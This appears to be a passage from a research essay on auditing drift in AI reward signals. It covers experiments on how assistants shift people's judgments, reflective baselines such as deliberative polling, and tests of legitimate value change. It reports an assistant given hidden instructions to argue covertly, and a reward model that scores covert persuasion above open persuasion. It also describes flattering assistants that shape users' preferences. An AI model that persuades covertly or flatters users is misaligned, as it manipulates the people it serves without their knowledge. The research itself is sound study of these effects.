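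- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject arose naturally.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

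Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month were votes, covert argument would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

One reason for the small covert effect is that the argument seldom reached people. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. They can also estimate the effect on people whom the covert instructions actually reached. The instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so

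effect of exposure ≈ effect of assignment / difference in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. This assumes that the instructions could affect people's views only through those conversations. The result is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure is only part of the explanation. The remarks themselves were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

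The comparison is somewhat biased against covert argument, because the survey measured the effect of the open conversation immediately and the effect of most covert remarks much later. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opportunity for covert argument in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting this figure as causal, since people's behavior during the experiment determined who was in the group. They canceled a planned second survey, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

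Reward signals may favor covert persuasion over open persuasion. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages that had led to a covert remark and generated openly persuasive replies to the same messages. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. Training a persuasive assistant with this reward model would therefore encourage the assistant to argue less openly.

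The main limitation for estimating the no-AI counterfactual is that the control group also used an AI assistant for eight weeks. The 1-point estimate therefore measures the effect of adding a hidden instruction to the assistant, and excludes any influence the ordinary assistant had on everyone.

### What ordinary use does

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closer to ordinary use. For the second of the three dilemmas, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think and not to recommend an action or promote any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

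Compared with the readers, all three groups moved towards personal interests, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a scale built from six-point ratings. This shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Models with no persuasive instructions therefore had as large an effect as the open argument about basic income, though on a different measure. On the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, there was no longer a detectable difference between these groups and the readers.

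The conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, and the extra thinking time could explain some of the shift. Both groups saw AI text, so comparing them doesn't measure any effect of seeing it. Auditors have reason to ask panelists when they last used an assistant, because judgments collected straight after a conversation may reflect a passing mood.

A shift that fades within minutes says little about years of use, because repeated small effects might add up or might keep fading. The evidence on longer periods is observational. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs that people's ideas were becoming more alike, using WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches and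 broad themes near the root. Their main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They measured the diversity of a set of concepts by

D_lineage = 1 − log E[|T| / |T_uv|] / log |T|

where |T| is the size of the whole tree and |T_uv| is the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts drawn at random from the set. If every pair is unrelated, the smallest shared branch is the whole tree and diversity is 1. If all the concepts are identical, it is 0.

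Overall, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users gave results in the same direction on all six measures of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

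A new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent human data, and people may start using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur, and they call for randomized trials. Even if new versions do narrow what people write about, messages to a chatbot are not judgments of answers, and someone may raise fewer moral topics without changing their mind on any of them. Everyone in the data also used ChatGPT, so the analysis cannot be used to estimate how people would have judged answers without it.

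### Withholding or varying access at random

An auditor can better estimate how far AI has changed people's judgments by paying a random half of a panel to stop using AI, then asking everyone to judge the same pairs of answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a model for this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, though they measured people's social lives, not their judgments. They assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and ChatGPT's conversation list showed whether anyone had used it on another device. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness, by 0.10 standard deviations.

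The study also shows how such a design can go wrong. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who would refuse. Of those assigned to 14 days who finished the study, 81% fully complied. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. If the people who dropped out would have judged differently from those who stayed, the comparison between the groups is no longer fair.

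Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would have put to AI. This also complicates an audit, because those people may have got their opinions from a chatbot. Two weeks without AI may not be enough to undo the effects of several years of use. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) calls a treatment "scarring" when its effects remain after the event, and treats people who have received such a treatment as still treated in later periods. A withdrawal experiment therefore measures the part of AI's influence that wears off quickly.

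The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study in which each participant goes from normal chatbot use to a block they can bypass, then to a full block, and then back to normal use. Comparing participants with themselves removes fixed differences between users and abstainers, but people may change between phases for other reasons, as they did in the values experiment. Varying the order of the phases would help separate those changes from the effects of access.

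If too few people will give up AI, an auditor can vary the kind they use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigning 981 people to different conversation topics and to either text or one of two voices for four weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a similar 28-day trial in which people also said whether they would turn to AI or a human in various situations. According to the paper's title, AI support "shifts preferences" even when people have not chosen it.

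To study how gentle answers affect judges, the auditor could give half the panel an assistant that softens corrections and the other half one that states them plainly. After some weeks, both halves would judge the same pairs of answers. This tests the feedback loop directly, and nobody has to give up AI, but it estimates the effect of one style compared with another, not the effect of using AI compared with not using it.

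Detecting a difference of one point, the size of the covert effect on basic income, takes about 52,600 judgments per group by the calculation used for the present-day panel. That is about 36 times as many as detecting a difference of six points.

### Comparing heavy and light users

Comparing people by how much they use AI is much cheaper, because it needs only a survey or usage records, but the results are easy to misread. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the assigned topics and formats had no overall effect on well-being, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already doing badly may have used the chatbot more. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because participants chose how much to use it.

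The same ambiguity would affect an audit. If heavy users prefer gentle answers, they may have got used to such answers by using assistants, or people who already liked gentle answers may enjoy assistants more and so use them more.

Grouping people by exposure is safer inside a randomized experiment, provided the grouping uses information from before the experiment began. Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's earlier conversations under the covert instructions to predict how often basic income would come up. During the experiment, the third of the covert group with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but the effect on their views was no larger. This counts against the simple idea that influence grows with every exposure, although the range of exposure was narrow.

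How long people have used AI may matter more than how much they use it each day. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer when they stopped, while the time they usually spent on AI each day made no difference. An auditor who records only current use could miss this effect.

### Difference-in-differences

When an auditor cannot control who uses AI but can survey people before and after some of them start, the usual method is difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that started using AI. Rahman and colleagues write it as

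τ = (μ_c,p − μ_c,1) − (μ_B,p − μ_B,1)

where μ is a group's average score, c is the group that talked to AI, B is the comparison group, 1 is the first measurement and p is a later one.

Suppose a government gives teachers in one region an AI assistant a year before it gives one to teachers in another. Teachers in both regions judge the same pairs of blunt and gentle answers at the start and end of that year.

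| Region | Prefer blunt answer at start | Prefer blunt answer a year later | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With assistant | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Without assistant | 66% | 60% | −6 points |

The estimated effect is −20 − (−6) = −14 points. A before-and-after comparison would have given −20, and a comparison of the two regions at the end would have given −10. The no-AI counterfactual for the first region is 70 − 6 = 64%.

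With 1,000 separate judges in each region at each date, the standard error is

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.66 × 0.34 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 1,000] ≈ 0.030

or three points, so the 95% interval runs from about −20 to −8. That covers only sampling error. The method assumes that without the assistant both regions would have changed by the same amount. Different starting levels do no harm, but different trends do, and people who take up AI early may already be changing faster than those who hold back. Surveys from earlier years can show whether the regions used to move together.

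With only two regions, a local newspaper campaign in one of them could produce the whole difference. It is better to spread the rollout over many regions and draw their starting dates at random. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) shows that when the dates are random, the standard estimate is a weighted average of the causal effects of changing when people start.

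Influence that spreads between people also biases the estimate. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which AI's influence carried over into unrelated conversations between people. Suppose teachers without the assistant moved six points, four of them because they talked to colleagues who have it. Without AI they would have moved only two points, so the true effect in the first region is −18, not −14. If AI changes what everyone reads in the national press, both regions shift together and the subtraction removes that effect entirely. Assigning whole towns or workplaces, rather than individuals, keeps more of the spread between people inside the treated group, but it doesn't help with national media.

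A year later, the second region gets the assistant too and the comparison ends. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) states that once everyone has started treatment, no method that relies on a comparison group can recover the effects in later periods. People who were already using the assistant when the surveys began also add little, because nobody recorded their judgments beforehand. Zhao and colleagues expect experiments with new users to become harder as the number of non-users shrinks, which leaves withdrawal as the main alternative.

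An auditor who wants this estimate should survey people who do not yet use AI while there are still enough of them, and survey them again after they start. Once everyone uses AI, experiments can still estimate the effects of less AI or different AI, but estimates of the effect of AI compared with no AI will depend on old data and assumptions.

### Using the estimate

The general panel prefers the blunt answer in 40% of comparisons. If the auditor has reason to think that the teachers' result applies to this panel, removing the induced change of −14 points gives a no-AI counterfactual of 54%, or between 48% and 60% allowing for sampling error. AI would then account for 14 points of the 30-point fall since 2022, and other causes for the remaining 16. The auditor should report the range and the study design behind it, because a withdrawal experiment and a staggered rollout measure different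 parts of AI's influence.

Some of the 14-point change may come from teachers who learned that pupils take gentle corrections better, and some may come from teachers who got used to flattery. The size of the change does not show how much came from each group. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. That is larger than the change their open conversation produced in views on basic income, and few people would want a reward signal to undo it.

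## Measuring against what people would endorse on reflection

A no-AI counterfactual can show how far an assistant moved the teachers' judgments, but not whether they judged better before or after. A historical snapshot and a present-day panel have the same limit. If the 2022 labelers prefer a blunt answer about antibiotics and today's panel prefers a gentle one, whichever group is used as the baseline, the other group's preference counts as a mistake.

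Reflection could correct either group. Suppose both learned that many patients who read the gentle answer never reached the correction in its fourth sentence and went on to demand antibiotics. Some of today's panelists might then switch to the blunt answer. If both groups learned instead that patients understood the two answers equally well, some of the 2022 labelers might admit that they had been needlessly harsh. In either case, people would be revising their judgments by their own standards, so a reflective baseline doesn't require the auditor to decide in advance whether the past or the present was right.

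### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed this kind of standard as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing over box A would respect Fred's decision, but in a sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

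For most questions, supplying one missing fact wouldn't be enough, so the AI would have to predict how people's wishes would develop. Yudkowsky proposes finding out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". He includes the last condition because people form their views in company, and predicting each person's conclusions separately would miss that. The AI would then act on the wishes that cohere across people. A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this differs from a majority vote.

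Yudkowsky argues largely from moral growth. Like the critics of historical snapshots, he points to slavery, and he expects later generations to judge some common practice of today as harshly. He also doubts that people in the past should have a veto over later changes, because Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, including changes that most people now consider progress.

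Yudkowsky describes three ways a prediction of someone's wishes can be doubtful, and all of them apply to an audit. Spread is how unpredictable the outcome is. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B after a one-line explanation, so the distance is short. If spread and muddle are too high, he wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer. An auditor can likewise report that reflection did not settle an item, and can give less weight to verdicts that panelists can't explain to someone who missed the discussion.

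### Ideal advisors and their critics

Philosophers have used a similar idea to say what is good for an individual. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) presents Peter Railton's account as the view that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The fully informed self advises me rather than simply choosing for itself. Someone who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but might still want their uninformed self to read one. Michael Smith's account of reasons for action is similar, with a fully rational self as the advisor.

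David Enoch objects that these theories cannot explain why they idealize people. He compares idealizing to charging a watch's battery before checking the time, which makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and charging the battery would be pointless. Enoch therefore thinks that anyone who improves people's judgments before trusting those judgments must believe that the right answer does not depend on them.

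Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with a different analogy. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them clean their palate between flavors and varies the order. These precautions only make sure that the person is reacting to what each flavor is really like, so the tester needs no independent fact about which flavor is best. The reply also suggests that a briefing for a reflective panel should describe what each option would be like for the people who have to live with it. In the antibiotics case, that includes what patients understood and did after reading each answer.

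Sobel had earlier argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that basing well-being on fully informed preferences is unworkable. One difficulty is that an advisor comparing two very different lives, such as a monk's and a soldier's, seems to need experience of both. If the advisor lives one and then the other, the first will affect how they experience the second, but if they forget the first beforehand, they can't remember both when they choose. In 1995, Connie Rosati raised the related problem that it may take a particular kind of person to appreciate a particular life, and nobody can be every kind of person at once.

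Yudkowsky answered Sobel in the online discussion of *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, arguing that an AI could compare models of the two lives without living either, so it would not need to forget anything. He conceded that the effect of order is harder to deal with, but denied that someone who has lived a life is always the best judge of it. A heroin addict thinks heroin is a great idea, and that is no reason to give it to anyone else. This seems right, but someone must then decide which experiences inform a person's judgment and which only distort it.

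The objection is less serious for most test items, because people can compare two answers about antibiotics without having lived two lives. It matters more for an item that asks whether an assistant should encourage Derek to become a poet. Shemmer's own argument also makes the ideal easier for an auditor to approximate. He holds that what my fully informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what that self could reliably convey to me. If so, the judgment of people who have received a good explanation is closer to the right standard than that of an imagined being who knows everything.

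#### Reflection can lead to different places

A panel briefed by doctors worried about antibiotic resistance might come to favor blunt answers, while one briefed by patients whom doctors had humiliated might come to favor gentle ones. Each could stand by its verdict however much longer it reflected. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures may lead to different results, each best by its own criterion, and does not mind as long as all of them are good. The difference matters more to an auditor, because two such results can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a reward signal has drifted.

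More information would not necessarily remove the difference. According to a review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, people tend to assume that things would look the same to everyone who had full information, but one can believe in full information and still expect different answers.

The order of arguments can also change the verdict people reach. A panelist who first hears about a man whose soothing assistant let him make an expensive mistake may distrust every later argument for tact. Unlike Sobel's ice cream tester, who can clean the palate between flavors, a panelist can't erase one argument from memory before hearing the next. An auditor can check for order effects by giving different panels the arguments in different orders and comparing their verdicts.

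Choosing a procedure is itself a value judgment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences alone cannot settle what counts as "full information" or which conditions distort a choice, so anyone who corrects preferences has to bring in values from outside them. Yudkowsky accepts that his own proposal involves such a judgment: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

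A defender can reply that the other baselines also depend on a value judgment, since somebody chose the snapshot date and the panel members. With the reflective baseline, an auditor can at least partly check how much the choice of procedure matters. If panels with different briefings, moderators and orders of argument reach the same verdict on an item, the choice among those procedures made little difference to that verdict. If they disagree, the size of the disagreement shows how much the procedure matters. This check won't satisfy someone who rejects every procedure the auditor tried.

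### Deliberative polling

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have considered a question. The political scientist James Fishkin introduced deliberative polling to find out what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, stress that the result is hypothetical, since most of the public never takes part. To use the method for reward drift, an auditor would proceed as follows:

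1. Draw a random sample of the people whose judgments matter, and adjust it if some groups are less likely to accept.
2. Ask everyone to judge the test items before they see any material.
3. Give them a briefing with the relevant facts and the best case for each side. Advocates of both sides should check it first.
4. Divide them into small groups, with moderators who keep the discussion fair and do not offer opinions. Let the groups question experts who disagree with one another.
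5. Ask everyone to judge the same items again, privately.
6. Put the same items to a control group at both dates, without the briefing or discussion.

Suppose the participants preferred the blunt answer in 40% of comparisons at first and in 55% after deliberating, while the control group went from 40% to 43%. The difference-in-differences estimate of deliberation's effect is 15 − 3 = 12 points. The reflective baseline is still the set of judgments participants made after deliberating, with its 55% preference for the blunt answer. The control group is used only to estimate how much of the change deliberation produced.

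Twelve citizens' assemblies, which combine learning and discussion in a similar way, give an idea of how much people really change. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, uses surveys that 407 members of these assemblies completed before and after deliberating on topics such as climate policy, a bridge in Fremantle and begging in Uppsala. Members rated statements about the issue, called considerations, and ranked possible policies. The Deliberative Reason Index then measures whether people who think alike about the considerations also rank the policies alike. For each pair of members, let c be the correlation between their ratings of the considerations and p the correlation between their policy rankings. Then

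index = 1 − 2 × average of |c − p| over all pairs

If two people have c = 0.6 and p = 0.2, their index is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If discussion raises p to 0.5, the index rises to 0.8. Two people who disagree about everything can still score 1 if they disagree as much about the policies as about the considerations.

Across the twelve assemblies, the index rose by an average of 0.099 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.196). The average distance between members' answers fell about 6%, from 18.78 to 17.57. Deliberation therefore made people's views somewhat more consistent but left most of their disagreement in place. An auditor should expect the same of a reflective panel and record how divided it was on each item. A higher index also does not show that the members reached the right conclusion, because it does not depend on which policies they preferred.

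Deliberative polling usually gives participants a fixed set of options. If both answers to a question about antibiotics are poor, for example, even a thoughtful panel can only choose the less bad one. Revel and Pénigaud think such methods should guide public thinking but not produce binding decisions. That suits an audit, which can use reflective judgments, like a snapshot, as a warning.

### Guided reflection by one person at a time

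Group discussion is a poor way to learn what an individual wants from a personal assistant. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested a dialogue that helps a person work out what they value and turns the result into a reward model for that person. In their first study, 21 participants decided whether a simulated agent was behaving respectfully as it picked apples in an orchard it shared with others. The dialogue had five steps:

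1. The system sorted examples of the agent's behavior into groups and showed the participant a typical example from each.
2. The participant said whether each one was respectful and why.
3. A language model guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others. The participant explained whether these mattered, and could go back and revise earlier answers.
4. The system found the example it was least sure how to classify and asked the participant about it.
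5. The language model then used the whole conversation to judge new examples on the participant's behalf.

For the fourth step, let p₁ be the probability the model gives to "respectful" and p₀ the probability it gives to "disrespectful". Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

which is highest when the two are equal.

With respectful and disrespectful examples weighted equally, the resulting reward models matched participants' later labels 68% of the time, compared with 59% without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, nine participants chose what a self-driving car should do in moral dilemmas, and the models matched 65% of the time with the dialogue and 53% without it. The dialogues took an average of about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each participant did worse than the dialogue-based models in the first study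 (59%) but better in the second (79%), so reflection was not always worth the time.

Participants labeled the test examples after the dialogue, which makes the gain hard to interpret. Several had changed their idea of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. The reward model may have matched their labels better because it had captured their values, or because they had adopted suggestions from the system that then judged the examples on their behalf. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by having some participants label the examples before the dialogue and by giving others a fixed list of features written by people.

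The participants also disagreed a good deal with one another. Together they used 12 features to judge respect, and only two participants relied on exactly the same set. If the item concerns how an assistant should treat a particular user, the auditor may need to compare the reward signal with each person's own reflective judgments, because a majority verdict could fail to represent almost everyone.

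### Judgments after living with the consequences

People can also reconsider an answer once they have used it. The browser extension in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* asked people to rate an AI conversation when it ended. If an email on the same topic and with similar wording arrived later, the extension showed them the conversation again and asked for a second rating. Over two weeks, eight people produced 71 pairs of ratings, made an average of 44 hours apart.

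Ratings of trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs, falling in 32 of them. Ratings of relevance changed in 54 pairs, falling in 36. One participant had emailed ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Reflecting before sending the email would not have revealed the repeal unless the participant had also checked the facts.

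The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Only trust showed a statistically significant change (P = 0.045), which is not very convincing when the researchers tested five qualities in eight people. Regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall. And an email about travel does not show that anyone took the trip the AI recommended, so some of the second ratings may reflect only the passage of time.

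For an audit, repeating comparisons would be better than repeating ratings. Panelists choose between two answers to a question from their own lives, receive one at random, and compare both again after acting on the one they received. Random assignment matters because people might otherwise defend the answer they first chose. The method works best when the consequences arrive soon and are easy to recognize, as with faulty code or a bad recipe. It is less suitable when people never learn whether the advice was sound, as can happen when a patient recovers from a cold without antibiotics.

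### Forecasting where values are heading

If reflection takes years, an auditor might try to predict its results. The usual test is to hide all survey results after a certain year, forecast them from the earlier ones and compare the forecast with what people said. The General Social Survey, which has followed American opinion since 1972, has a long enough record for this.

Language models have predicted past changes in that survey more accurately than simple trend lines, but the results may have been in their training data. A forecast of the 2024 survey by GPT-4o, whose training ended before the results came out, was a fairer test. The model predicted that social attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they became less liberal, especially among Republicans and young adults.

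Even an accurate forecast would not show what people would endorse on reflection. Values can change because people have reasoned well, because they are afraid or because AI has influenced them, and a forecast includes changes of all three kinds. A developer who trained an assistant to match predicted values might also help make the prediction come true. Forecasts are more useful for choosing what to study. If the model predicts that opinion on an item will change soon, the auditor can put that item before a deliberative panel and see whether people's views move in the predicted direction after they deliberate.

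### A reflective drift score

Deliberation is too expensive to use on thousands of comparisons, and it would change little on most of them. The auditor can concentrate on disputed items, such as those where the preferred answer differs between the historical snapshot and the present-day panel, or between the old and new reward signals. The reflective drift score is the change, from the old reward signal to the new one, in agreement with people's post-deliberation judgments on these items.

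Several panels should judge the same items independently, each with its own members and moderators. Some of them should also have briefings by different writers and hear the arguments in a different order. Suppose four panels each judge 60 disputed items, and the auditor counts how often the 2022 and 2026 reward signals match each panel's majority:

| Panel | Matches, 2022 signal | Matches, 2026 signal | Change |
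|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| B | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| C | 42 | 30 | −12 |
| D | 38 | 34 | −4 |
| Average | 39 (65%) | 33 (55%) | −6 (−10 points) |

The changes have a standard deviation of 4.7 items, so the standard error of their average is 4.7 / √4 ≈ 2.3 items, or 3.9 percentage points. With only four panels, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 3.18 standard errors, or about −22 to +2 points. The new signal matched all four panels less well, but the result is compatible with no drift. Eight panels with the same average and spread would narrow the interval to between about −17 and −3 points.

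The members of a panel read the same briefing and listened to one another, so one persuasive member could have moved many of them. Treating them as independent judges and calculating the error from their number would therefore greatly understate it. The spread between panels includes the effect of persuasive members, but not influences that all the panels share, such as a fact missing from every briefing or years of using similar assistants. It also does not measure how the result would change with a different set of disputed items.

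The auditor should also publish the panels' verdicts on each item. If all four panels prefer the blunt answer about antibiotics, that is evidence against a reward signal that prefers the gentle one. If the panels split two to two, the item is unsettled, and the auditor can report the score both with and without such items. Because the auditor chose the test items for being contentious, 55% agreement on them doesn't mean the reward signal is wrong almost half the time in general use.

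### When AI briefs, moderates or replaces the panel

AI could make these panels much cheaper by writing the briefings, leading the discussions or replacing the participants. Each use risks bringing back the influence that reflection is supposed to correct.

An AI briefing can change people's views even if the AI's instructions are neutral, as the chatbots did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues. If the AI learned from feedback similar to that used for the reward signal under test, its briefing may also inflate the agreement score, as panelists do when they submit chatbot answers. A fixed text that people have written and checked is safer, partly because critics can read exactly what every panelist saw.

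The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator built by Tessler and colleagues, writes statements intended to express a group's common ground, and participants preferred them to statements by human mediators. Flechtner objects that this preference does not show whether people took in one another's reasons or merely found the wording acceptable. An AI moderator might also steer a group, but human moderators can too, and cheaper moderation would allow more panels. An auditor can test AI moderators by randomly assigning panels to human or AI moderation. If the AI-moderated panels prefer the gentle answer ten percentage points more often, the auditor has an estimate of the moderator's influence and a reason not to pool the results.

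The most tempting shortcut is to use AI agents in place of human participants. Flechtner reports 1,980 runs in which groups of five AI agents completed the assemblies' surveys on the same twelve topics. The runs covered 11 setups built from five families of models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a third of the runs, the agents completed the survey twice without discussion, which showed how much their answers varied even when they hadn't discussed the topic. In the rest, they discussed the topic for two rounds between the two surveys.

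The discussions looked good. An automated measure of qualities such as respect and justification gave them 2.94 out of 4, compared with 2.98 for a human deliberative poll. The agents' answers changed much less than people's had, and in a different way:

| Measure | Citizens' assemblies | AI groups told to follow deliberative norms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rise in the Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
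| Average distance between members before | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Average distance between members after | 17.57 | 6.77 |

The AI groups began with about a third of the human groups' diversity and moved slightly apart, whereas people moved closer together. The AI groups' gain on the index was largest for the bridge in Fremantle, at about 0.24, and was negative for begging in Uppsala and health care reform in Switzerland. The simulation therefore did worst on the contested moral questions, where an auditor would most want a reflective panel.

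Some of this similarity results from the design. Most groups consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner turned off the random variation in their answers. But even groups that mixed model families had a starting distance of only about 9.5. In 60 further runs, Flechtner gave the agents different outlooks based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, well above the human figure, but the index did not improve. The agents came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people discussing the same topics had come to agree more about both, especially the policies. Several of the developers have since released stronger models, which might do better, although Flechtner cites a comparison of 54 models in which newer and larger ones were not consistently closer to people.

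An auditor can still use simulated panels to find confusing items or missing arguments before paying real participants. Counting the simulated verdicts in the drift score would be a mistake, even if their average looked plausible. Eight runs of similar models would tend to agree, so the spread between panels would shrink and the auditor's estimate of what people think on reflection would look precise even though no people were asked.

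## Deciding which changes in human judgment are legitimate

A reflective panel can show which judgments people keep after discussion, but an auditor can't convene one for every judgment that has changed. Often the auditor has only the old choice, the new one and some evidence of what happened in between, and must decide whether the reward signal should follow the new choice. The table sorts the earlier examples of people who changed their judgments of blunt and gentle answers.

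| | The reward signal ought to follow the change | The reward signal ought not to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI caused the change** | A man acted on soothing advice, lost money and now wants to hear "No" first. | After years of flattery from an assistant, a woman takes any plain correction as an insult and wants the gentle answer. |
| **AI did not cause the change** | A father learned from a health campaign how often people misuse antibiotics, and now prefers the blunt answer. | A labeler near the end of his shift picks the blunt answer because it is shorter. |

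Three of the four now prefer the blunt answer, one of them for a bad reason. Whether each change is legitimate depends on how the person came to change, and there are several competing tests for that.

### Who steered the change

One way to test whether a change in someone's values is legitimate is to look at how it happened, much as a government's legitimacy can be judged by how it came to power rather than by its policies. Under this test, legitimacy depends on how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Asking whether the new values are better gives a different answer before and after the change, because people judge it by the values they hold at the time.

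Suppose a woman doesn't enjoy blunt answers but suspects they would serve her better. She sets her assistant to be blunt for a month, dislikes the first week and gradually comes to value the style. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning that she acts for the sake of a value she only partly grasps so far. She could have switched back on any day. The change would fail the test if she had acquired the same taste from a group that isolated its members and wore them down, because she couldn't have switched back.

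Much of AI's influence falls between these cases. An assistant that becomes gentler because gentle answers get better ratings doesn't coerce anyone, and its users can stop using it. But they never set out to change, they may not notice that they have, and the company profits if they keep coming back. Such a change scores in the middle on the test, but the auditor still has to decide whether the reward signal should follow it. A change can also fail the test even if almost everyone would welcome it. For example, a single irreversible treatment that made people less cruel would fail because nobody could undo its effects.

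Respect for self-determination is also a reason to object when AI blocks a change that people would have made themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "value collapse", in which an explicit measure narrows people's attention to what it measures. Students and teachers who concentrate on grades may stop noticing curiosity, and then lose the chance to learn that they care about it. AI can intensify this by optimizing a fixed list of criteria more thoroughly than people would. A person reading job applications may realize from an unusual candidate's application that the firm has been looking for the wrong things, but a system trained on the firm's existing criteria will pass over that candidate.

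A labeling project can have the same problem. If the instructions list the same three qualities to reward year after year, labelers may stop noticing a fourth, and the reward signal will keep matching their labels. Low drift is then a sign that people have stopped revising their judgments. An auditor can guard against this by asking some panelists to compare answers without a list of criteria and to explain what mattered to them.

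### Preferences about being changed

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) look to people's own views about change to decide which changes are legitimate. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, as when someone has a racist reaction and wishes they didn't. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. For example, someone may want to get better at taking criticism but refuse to do it through subliminal messages. So even a change whose result the person wanted can be illegitimate if they object to how it came about.

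Franklin and colleagues draw on several standards for judging the route. Under one, hidden influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls influence manipulative if it does not engage people's ability to choose reflectively. The economist Richard Thaler objects to designs that benefit the designer but leave the person they influence worse off. The woman in the table could object under all three standards, because flattery influenced her without giving her a reason, probably without her noticing, and to the benefit of a company that wanted her to return.

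This test is practical because an auditor can ask people which methods they accept. But preferences about change can also change. A user who tells an assistant "I trust your judgment more than mine" has in effect approved whatever it does next. If the assistant encouraged that trust, it also influenced the approval. Preferences can also conflict, and Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one.

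People also differ in how they prefer to reflect. Some feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Such a person might trust their anger at a soothing but useless reply more than the balanced view they would reach in a discussion group.

### Endorsement from the later standpoint

Kanwal and Tran turn their measure of how people look back on events into a test:

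D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl is the person's dissatisfaction with the course of events τ, judged by their preferences θ_T at time T. ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the auditor will tolerate.

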